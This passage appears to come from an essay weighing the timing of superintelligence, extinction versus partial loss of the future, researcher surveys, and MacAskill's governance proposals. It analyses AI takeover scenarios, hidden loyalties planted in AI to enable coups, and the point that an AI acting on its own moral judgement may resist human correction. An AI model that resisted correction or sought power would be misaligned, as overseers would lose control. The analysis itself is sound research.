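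### Delay measured in the lives of people alive today

On a person-affecting view, waiting can do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved many of them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that people should assign at least a 1 percent chance that some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. Someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that these people will die of old age before the technology arrives.

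His 2026 paper works out the trade-off for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares its development to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

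(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent figure is also based on an average across everybody. The average is the same whether 97 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years, or there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives that long. Few people would accept either just because average life expectancy rises slightly. The calculation shows how large the possible benefit is, but it is a poor guide to how much risk anyone should impose on others.

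#### How long to wait

People can also launch superintelligence later, after more work on safety. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some results are:

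| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research lowers it at a moderate pace. If the research is very fast, a short delay is enough to make the system safe enough, and if it is very slow, many people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes.

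With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the person-affecting calculation gives an optimal wait of 9.4 years and a final extinction risk of 18.6 percent. At the same rate of progress and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the impersonal calculation above gave a wait of 38 years and a final risk of 0.9 percent. The person-affecting wait is much shorter because the main harm from waiting is the death of existing people rather than the end of civilisation.

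Bostrom's simple model overstates the near-term loss from delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people who will die within the next 80 years will not die within the next ten. If 1 percent die each year during the delay, which roughly accounts for today's population ageing, the best delay in the same example is about 17 years instead of 9.4.

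#### Discounting, quality of life and age

Discounting later years of life reduces the value of living for centuries, so it usually favours a longer wait. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best delay in the example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

Discounting can instead shorten the best delay if life after a successful launch is much better, because waiting also postpones the better life. If life becomes twice as good, the best delay is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years at 3 percent. A still better life shortens the delay further, but never below about 3.6 years at 3 percent, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

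People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom finds that a realistic amount of this caution lengthens the delays, but not dramatically.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the same example without discounting, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Sick, poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour moving faster. One exception is the view that people gain little from living beyond about seventy, which implies that the young have the most to lose from a rushed launch. Bostrom thinks this view is appealing because old age today often brings poor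 health and loneliness.

Better medicine could make waiting less deadly even without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. In most of his models, he assumes that only superintelligence can greatly extend life, and the short delays in his results depend partly on that assumption.

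#### When a pause helps most

A more detailed version of Bostrom's model distinguishes the years before anyone can build AGI from the time after a working system exists. Researchers can do only so much beforehand because they do not know exactly what the system will be like. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

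This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress. If the most useful precautions, such as laws or international agreements, take a long time to prepare, hurrying through the earlier period could leave people too little time to prepare them.

Tests of the finished system could help people decide how long to pause. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test 20 percent of the time, and one with a 5 percent chance passes 95 percent of the time, so the safer system is almost five times as likely to pass. But a system with a 10 percent risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20 percent risk. The tests are therefore much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at choosing between moderately dangerous ones. They are also useless if the people in charge will launch the system whatever the results.

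#### The impersonal question

Bostrom originally planned to study the best timing from an impersonal perspective too. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that he had left this for future work, which "might never get done". In the discussion there, he said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He thought it was worth examining separately because it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament.

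These delegates might agree more than the two calculations suggest. If a pause of a few months greatly reduced the risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile on either view. They would disagree about whether to extend the pause for decades to remove the last few percentage points of risk.

### If AI replaced humanity

The impersonal case for delay usually assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value, which Barnett (2026) disputes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. An asteroid could leave Earth without intelligent life, but Barnett argues that AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own and might settle the galaxies. Barnett considers this outcome a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not the loss of 10²³ or more future lives that Bostrom had in mind.

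If Barnett is right, people should weigh the deaths AI might cause against those it might prevent. Any AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also transform medicine. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point.

About 62 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent all deaths except those from extinction, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 points to break even. Barnett's first delay would avoid 800 million expected deaths but allow 62 million that AI would have prevented, while his second would avoid 80 million but allow 620 million. These counts leave out how long the survivors would live, but they support his judgement in both cases.

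The benefits could take much longer to arrive than this calculation assumes. In a reply, Charlie Guthmann notes that new drugs take at least about seven years to be approved, and that doctors already know how to prevent many deaths that still happen. Even if powerful enough AI arrived in 2030, he would not expect it to significantly change the drugs people use until the early 2040s. A one-year delay might still postpone all the benefits by a year, but fewer people would die because of it if AI could prevent only some deaths.

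Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. This is a good reason to expect experience with AI to help. But a plane crash leaves other people alive to redesign the plane, so the comparison is weak for failures that could kill everyone or permanently remove people from power.

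#### Whether the replacement would be as good

A commenter named Denkenberger replied that the replacement argument works only if a future run by AI would have almost exactly the same value as one run by people, because a takeover that made the future even slightly worse would cause an enormous permanent loss. In the terms used earlier, Barnett's argument makes AI takeover a matter of Flourishing rather than Surviving, and a small difference in Flourishing can still outweigh every death this century.

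Barnett answered that this assumes people would remain in control for billions of years if they prevented a takeover now. He thinks they would probably lose control later anyway, so preventing one now would extend human rule only briefly by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that people will probably lose control eventually, but said the stakes would still be astronomical if they had even a 1 percent chance of keeping it.

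If a future run by AI would be worth 90 percent as much as one run by people, and preventing a takeover now has a 1 percent chance of keeping people in control permanently, then preventing it is worth 0.1 percent of the future. That is as much as would be lost in five million years as galaxies recede beyond reach. So the stakes are much smaller if Barnett's reply is right, but, at least for a total utilitarian, they are still far larger than the interests of people alive today.

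A better defence is that nobody knows whether AI would make the future better or worse. Barnett rejects the idea that only biological minds can be conscious, and thinks those who support delay must show that delay would have a predictable and permanent effect. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, likewise suggested that any difference in value might become negligible over time. If people have no idea which kind of civilisation would be better, even a permanent difference between them is no reason to prefer either.

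Dylan Richardson argued that AI minds could be much stranger than Barnett expects. They might have only brief experiences that end with each task, or suffer unless people reward them, and they might never try to build a civilisation. Some of these possibilities would make an AI takeover nearly as bad as the end of all life, or worse. It seems unreasonable to be confident in any of them, or to assume that they exactly balance the chance of a better civilisation.

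Toby Tremlett pointed out that AI could also help someone kill everyone before AI systems can keep themselves running. If an engineered disease wiped out humanity, the power stations would soon fail and the AI systems would stop, so the replacement argument does not apply to this danger.

For someone who accepts the replacement argument, other existential risks may be a reason to hurry. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point but add a one percent risk of wars or pandemics that would leave no successor. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90 percent as much as a human one, and people would keep control permanently without a takeover, the delay gains about 0.1 percent of the future and loses about one percent. If the AI civilisation would be worth nothing, the gain and loss are about equal. If the delay would instead reduce the risk of takeover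 by 20 points, it gains about 2 percent even when the AI civilisation would be worth 90 percent as much, which is more than it loses.

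## Surveys and judgements of researchers

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate about extinction and the quality of the future, in which voters also disagreed about whether a civilisation of AI systems would count as survival. Users voted by placing their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement that it is better, "on the margin", to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, explained that "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two kinds of work. Voters therefore had to judge what extra work could achieve as well as how much was at stake.

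### What voters meant by extinction

"Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so Tremlett would not count it as extinction if AI systems killed everyone and then lived good lives of their own. Ryan Greenblatt, who thought an AI takeover had about a one in three chance of killing nearly everyone, said his answer depended on whether takeovers that didn't kill nearly everyone also counted.

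Voters handled the definition differently, so two people with the same worries about AI could vote on opposite sides. According to *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention but disagreed with the statement, because he saw work on that risk as mainly improving futures in which some intelligence survives. William Kiely fairly strongly agreed, and said he had ignored the definition because it changed the ordinary meaning of the words.

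Tremlett considered counting a takeover by AI systems without consciousness as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what counts as extinction. On the Forum's page for the event, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill proposed asking about four aims instead: securing any future at all for intelligent life from Earth, making human control more likely, improving futures that humans control, and improving those that AI controls. He expected few people who understood the original statement to agree with it, because most work on AI safety does not serve the first aim.

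### Why people voted as they did

Tremlett's thread preserves the voters' reasons for disagreeing but not how their votes were spread along the line, so it isn't evidence of how many took each side.

Many of those who agreed doubted that anyone could deliberately improve the distant future. A voter writing as Buck thought that making good futures better was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much less tractable. Another, Mjreard, accepted that going from 98 to 99 percent of the possible value is worth as much as going from zero to 1 percent, but still put preventing extinction first because it seemed like one of the very few things with lasting effects.

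Other voters worried about whose idea of a better future would win. Tremlett suspected that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would seem bad to him today, whereas most moral views favour preventing extinction. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that capturing 5 percent more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5 percent less for everyone else. Unlike extinction, which is a loss for nearly everyone, one group's permanent loss of territory may be another group's gain.

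Robi Rahman argued that people could secure survival first and improve the future later, because new technologies may be most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them. Rahman acknowledged that superintelligent AI might be an exception, since its arrival could settle the future's values just as early.

Some of those who disagreed thought that more people were already working on extinction, or that it was too unlikely to be the top priority. Barnett saw very few plausible ways for all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, to die out within the next century. But many others disagreed because they feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, for example if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Their votes are weak evidence about the importance of small permanent losses, because someone who doubts that survival is good has no reason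 to prioritize it, however small the other losses are.

One critic on the event's page thought the exercise was unhelpful. The critic argued that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, and that publicly discussing whether to trade extinction risk for other benefits might put off potential allies.

### MacAskill's probabilities

Participants in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* gave very different estimates of the chance that all intelligent life from Earth would go extinct. One participant, finm, put it at much less than 1 percent this century. MacAskill, who framed the question as whether civilisation would pass a point of no return, answered "idk 1%-5%". Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said about 90 percent unless governments enforced a global ban on building superintelligence. His figure was higher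 partly because he counted an AI takeover that wiped out the biosphere as extinction, since he did not think AI successors would matter morally.

Mogensen thought extinction was at least as likely as lock-in this century, though he said he had not thought about it much. He worried mainly about an engineered pandemic, and doubted that another species would develop a technological culture if humans died out. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely than extinction.

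By May 2026, MacAskill had lowered his estimate. In a reply to Hutchinson, he gave less than a 1 percent chance that an event by 2100 would permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He gave more than a 50 percent chance to an event that would meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He said the chance was lower for an event whose effects people could also predict, but not by enough to change the comparison.

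These two probabilities do not settle which problem is bigger, because MacAskill did not say how large a meaningful effect would be. If the chances are exactly 1 and 50 percent, the second kind of event would have to change the future's value by 2 percent on average to put as much value at stake as the first. That change could also be for the better.

Several people challenged the low figure or the reasoning behind it. A commenter named Jari asked whether MacAskill had considered weapons that people might invent in the next 75 years, or mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Mirror life is a good test of his reasoning because it might harm animals and plants as well as people, which would make it less likely that another species could rebuild civilisation.

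Tristan Katz questioned MacAskill's claim that humanity would usually survive an AI takeover. MacAskill replied that, if AI took power, the human species would have perhaps an 80 percent chance or more of still existing after 2100. He reasoned that our civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight preference for keeping some people alive would be enough to ensure survival. Another commenter, Linch, expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5 percent of people or more than 95 percent. This dispute matters greatly to people alive today but hardly affects MacAskill's figure of less than 1 percent, because AI systems that killed everyone could still spread to the stars.

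### A summit survey that ranked concentrated power first

In the same reply, MacAskill reported a survey he had run at a summit on existential security in February 2026. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. Combining the rankings with Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person places it, produced this order:

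| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tie) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate) |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people responded, and MacAskill warned that they were probably self-selected. If the attendees were evenly divided between the top two areas, a random sample of 16 would split 10 to 6 or more unevenly about 45 percent of the time. The survey is therefore very little evidence of which of the two areas more attendees favoured.

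The ranking also concerns where one more person should work, not which danger is greatest. MacAskill estimated that AI safety received 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as work on extreme concentration of human power. Respondents might have put concentrated power first because so few people were working on it. They put space governance last, although the first division of space is one of the clearest ways a partial loss could become permanent. They may have thought this work could wait or that nobody could do much about it yet.

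A larger survey before the same summit points in a similar direction. Of 59 attendees, 43 wanted the field to do more to prevent people from using AI to seize power, while attendees on average leaned slightly towards less work on AI takeover. A critic noted that the organisers had invited people partly because of their views and had given them essays recommending this change. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Both surveys are reasonable evidence of what a small, closely connected community thought in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that its views were correct.

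### How much loss is "drastic"?

In May 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI estimated the chance that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had done too little technical safety research. They also estimated the chance that such a loss would occur because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, but individual answers ranged from about 2 to 98 percent.

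The word "drastically" may explain some of that range. One respondent found the question confusing because a future could be wonderful and still fall drastically short of what was possible. They answered 20 percent to both questions as a compromise between that reading and one in which people destroy the world.

In the comments, a reader asked whether a future 99.9 percent as good as it could have been would count as an existential catastrophe, since a thousandth of an astronomical amount of value is still astronomical. The survey's organiser had meant a large relative loss, and said that losing 0.1 percent would be very bad but not quite an existential catastrophe, while losing 10 percent would be one. Another commenter thought most people would reserve the term for a loss of at least 90 percent, and would call anything smaller a trajectory change.

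Suppose a respondent expects AI to destroy all the future's value with a probability of 10 percent, to remove 15 percent of it with a probability of 20 percent, and to remove 1 percent of it with a probability of 30 percent. With the same beliefs, they could give three very different answers:

| Smallest loss that counts as drastic | Probability of a drastic loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% |
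| 1% | 60% |

The 1 percent loss doesn't count at all under either of the higher thresholds, but under the lowest it counts as much as losing everything. The reader who raised the problem suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to lose, which for this respondent would be 13.3 percent. That question would weight each loss by its size, though respondents would still need to know whether to compare the outcome with the best achievable future or the one they had expected.

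The organiser had left the threshold vague because AI disasters seemed likely to destroy so much that the exact figure would not matter. If AI failures nearly always destroy at least 98 percent of the future, the three answers would be almost the same. But this reasoning assumes something close to Dichotomy for AI, so the results cannot also be evidence for Dichotomy.

### Forecasts of extinction and other disasters

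More recent surveys mostly ask about deaths or loss of control instead of lost value. Here are some of their results, newest first:

| Date | Respondents | Event | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Published March 2026 | Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
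| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | Experts on various risks | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% |

The newest figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, are for a catastrophe that up to nine tenths of humanity could survive and rebuild from, so they are not extinction estimates. The institute also asked about authoritarian government. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This outcome is closer to a partial loss of the achievable future than a death toll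 is, but those countries might become democracies again.

The Harvard audience's median was about ten times as high as the AI researchers', although the two groups answered almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, differences in the question's wording and format, and more than two years of progress in AI. The researchers disagreed widely. Their mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high estimates.

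The people who declined to answer may also have differed from those who answered. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had refused to take part in the 2023 survey because many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Some asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task.

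The 2022 figures come from a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. After months of exchanging arguments, the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, still differed by a factor of six. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were almost as far apart. Hadshar reports 12 percent for experts and 2.13 percent for superforecasters.

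The two groups' records so far give little reason to prefer either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. More questions will resolve by 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes to check whether the people who do best on them also hold different views about existential risk. But skill at predicting events eight years ahead may not carry over to predicting events that have never happened.

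These disagreements barely change the exchange rate derived earlier, under which a permanent one percent loss is as bad as 0.99 percentage points of added risk if the existing risk is 1 percent, and 0.75 points if it is 25 percent. They matter much more when the loss is compared with the total risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent, a certain one percent loss would be about as bad as all the extinction risk humanity faces this century. At the summit attendees' estimate of 25 percent, it would be only about 3 percent as bad as the total risk, or somewhat more if a future without human control would still be worth something.

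## Choices about transformative technology that could cost a few percent

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the quality of present and future life. They expect AI that can do research to produce a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years, so many of these developments would arrive at almost the same time. In a 2026 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi count an event as a grand challenge if people's decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

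A 10 percent chance of permanently losing one percent of the achievable future lowers expected value by 0.1 percent, which just reaches the threshold. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could kill everyone, but they fall below the threshold. Based on Ord's estimate of natural risk, eliminating all such risk would raise expected value by only about 0.01 percent.

The threshold is harder to apply to laws and institutions. Suppose a charter on the rights of AI systems would make the future 5 percent worse if it lasted forever. The charter would count as a grand challenge if it had more than a 2 percent chance of lasting, but nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one. The threshold also covers the decisions of everyone involved, so an event can easily pass it even if each person has almost no influence. The threshold is more useful for deciding what to study than where to spend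 money.

### Who controls advanced AI

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an automated army and civil service would remove this check. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) draws on research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar into how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Developers might make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, or give them loyalties that nobody can detect. A few people might also have exclusive access to the AI systems that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Even if the country were rich and peaceful afterwards, its rulers could permanently ignore most people's ideas about what is worth doing.

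Power could also concentrate without a coup. Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whose orders it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If superintelligent systems soon do more than 99 percent of the economy's work, that board could become something like a world government without anyone planning it.

The essay proposes that AI systems be required to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that testers look for hidden loyalties. It also recommends security rules that limit what even senior executives can do with the most capable systems. It suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that more than one branch of government oversee it. Other democracies could also strengthen their position. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or the machines that produce them, and new factories take years to build,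 so these countries will have bargaining power when demand for chips soars. They could gain more by building data centres and advanced factories. MacAskill admits that some of these steps could feed an arms race.

Spreading power is not obviously right under MacAskill's model of value, in which a future has to do well on many separate questions at once. Suppose there are five such questions, each decided by a different group with an independent 50 percent chance of being right. The groups get all five right only one time in 32. A single ruler with a 40 percent chance of being right about everything, and otherwise wrong about everything, gets all five right far more often, despite being less reliable on each question. MacAskill acknowledges this result but still mostly favours spreading power, because people are bad at recognising who would rule well and may conclude too readily that they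 would themselves. The case for a single ruler depends on being able to pick a good one, which nobody has shown how to do. Groups with different views can also argue, learn from each other and trade.

### A safety measure that concentrates power

MacAskill thinks that plans to make AI safer by having a single project build superintelligence look worse once the quality of the future counts as well as survival. How much worse depends on the size of the safety gain. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent if several companies compete, and 93 percent if a government merges them into one project that can afford to slow down. Let L be the share of the surviving future's value that people should expect to lose because of the merger. The two options are equally good when

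0.93 × (1 − L) = 0.90,

which gives a break-even loss of about 3.2 percent. In general, if a measure raises the chance of survival from P to P + d, the break-even loss is d / (P + d).

L depends on how much the merger raises the chance that power becomes permanently concentrated, and on how much worse the future would be if it did. Only the increase counts, because competition could also end with one company in charge.

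| Added chance of permanent concentration | Loss of value that cancels the safety gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 6.5% |

If the merger adds a 10 percent chance of a permanent autocracy that would lose 40 percent of the future's value, the expected loss is 4 percent. Expected value falls from 0.90 to about 0.893, so the companies should stay separate. If outside oversight halved the chance of autocracy but lowered safety by one percentage point, the merger's expected value would be 0.92 × 0.98, or about 0.902, slightly better than competition. A follower of Maxipok would choose the merger without oversight, which has the lowest expected value of the three options.

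The break-even loss is smaller if the catastrophe would leave something of value. If the danger is an AI takeover, and the AI systems would build a civilisation worth half as much as a human one, the break-even loss falls from 3.2 to 1.6 percent.

These figures are invented, but they show why the design of a project can matter as much as the decision to have one. MacAskill finds three designs most promising: one country leads while several of its companies share power under strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies leads with power balanced among its members, or the whole world runs a joint project.

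### The goals given to AI systems

Safety researchers try to ensure that AI systems cannot do serious harm even if they have harmful goals (control), that they let people correct them (corrigibility), or that they have good values (value alignment). Control and corrigibility might be enough to prevent a takeover, but they don't determine what people will do with obedient AI. MacAskill expects leaders to rely heavily on AI advice when making the most important decisions. An AI adviser that serves only its user's narrow interests could help a leader choose a worse future, much as a president surrounded by yes-men makes worse decisions than one with principled advisers.

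An AI system's values would matter even more if it took power. A system that cared slightly about people might leave them a thriving society on Earth and take only the resources beyond the solar system. It might use those resources for a flourishing civilisation of its own, for something worthless, or to torture simulations of its enemies. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, and better values would raise the value of the resulting civilisation from nothing to a fifth of a human one's. That improvement would be worth as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by two percentage points.

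MacAskill would like AI systems to be unsure about morality and to want whatever is actually right. A system with a slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning may correct the mistake, whereas one with a slightly mistaken moral view is more likely to resist changing it. He doubts that companies will build the systems he wants, because they prefer products that behave predictably and avoid controversy. His proposal also conflicts with safety, because a system that acts on its own judgement of what is right may resist human correction. Giving AI systems better values could therefore make a takeover more likely but its results less bad.

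### The legal standing of digital minds

Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings can copy themselves quickly, need less energy than people, and can travel between stars much more easily. If they can suffer or flourish, a mistake about their rights could affect most of the lives ever lived.

Giving digital minds too few rights or too many could be a serious mistake. If people own digital minds as they now own software, they may permanently mistreat an enormous population. If every digital mind can vote, a million that doubled in number every month would outnumber humans after about 13 months and could then outvote them on everything. A mistake could last because AI systems enforce the mistaken law, or because owners grow used to the profits. MacAskill does not expect digital minds to campaign for themselves, since the companies that build them will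 probably train them not to.

He has no proposal for how the two kinds of being should live together. "I have no clue what that good society looks like," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in an interview. He makes modest suggestions instead. Companies could hire people to work on the welfare of AI systems, as Anthropic has done, and governments could affirm that digital welfare matters before they know what this requires. He also wants public discussion of economic and political rights to start early, since most discussion so far has been about consciousness and suffering.

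Rights for AI systems could also make people safer, because a system that can earn and spend money has less to gain from seizing power. But giving AI systems too many rights too soon could make it easier for them to take control, so anyone designing these rights has to consider survival as well as fairness.

### Who may claim the resources of space

MacAskill thinks permanent decisions are quite a bit more likely about space than about digital rights. He fears the default rule will be "seizers keepers", under which whichever country or company reaches a resource first holds it indefinitely. A 2015 American law already goes some way toward this by allowing US citizens and companies to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty is unclear about which private uses of space it forbids.

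The damage could begin before anyone leaves the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. It would then be in the best position to claim other star systems.

MacAskill suggests delaying all this, for example through a temporary ban on large claims or a rule that applies only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, an idea he credits to Ord. Another rule could bar any single country or company from claiming most of the accessible galaxies this century. Almost no one in government expects rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years, so few people would object to such clauses today, but hardly any officials discuss them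 seriously. MacAskill thinks officials may have only a few years between realising that settlement is coming and seeing it happen.

A 20-year ban would put only about four billionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so even a tiny improvement in how people divide the rest would justify it. The greater danger is that only some countries would respect the ban, and those that broke it would then make the first claims. A ban achieves little unless people use the time to decide what should replace it. They would have to settle whether everyone alive gets an equal share, what to reserve for future people and digital minds, how many star systems to leave untouched, and whether owners may create beings that suffer.

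### Expiry dates

In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill similarly proposes that major new laws and institutions, especially those concerning AI rights, space or the control of AGI, should lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. If AI makes society change much faster, they could instead lapse after a fixed amount of computation.

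His example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the US-led project because the first terms were temporary.

Expiry dates have a serious weakness. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that whoever is stronger when an agreement runs out can dictate the new terms. If both sides know this, they may race to gain strength before the deadline, and the agreement may collapse early. Each renewal is also an opportunity to seize control. If every renewal carries a 10 percent chance that one party takes over for good, the chance of a takeover across five renewals is about 41 percent. Expiry dates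 therefore work best when power is likely to stay balanced or the agreement keeps it that way.

### Bargains that people can make only before they know who will win

The same essay argues that delaying every lasting agreement would be a mistake, because rival powers may be willing to share the future only while neither knows which of them will dominate it.

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining overwhelming power through AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each side cares about the logarithm of what it gets, it values every tenfold increase equally, and the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. But once one side is more than about 92 percent sure of winning, it will refuse an even split. At 99 percent, it will demand at least 9,120 units, leaving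 its rival with no more than 880.

Two powers sharing the future would not necessarily make it better, since dividing resources among more groups may only reduce the role of luck without improving the expected outcome. Sharing helps if the two societies trade or learn from each other, or if one preserves a good idea that the other would have suppressed. Sharing also gives both powers less reason to race.

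Enforcement is the main difficulty, because no higher authority could punish a country that was about to gain overwhelming power. The two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, or jointly build an AI-controlled force that upholds the agreement. Nobody has tested anything like this, and the essay expresses only somewhat more hope than doubt that it could work.

In early deals with each other, people could also permanently sell their share of the stars for too little, before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. The essay suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can stake, perhaps to 10 percent, and letting a later judge cancel deals that were clearly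 foolish when made.

Early agreement and delay are compatible if they apply to different questions. Governments could agree now on how to share power and resources, and leave open what anyone will eventually do with them.

### Time for moral reflection

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of haste by imagining the past century at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

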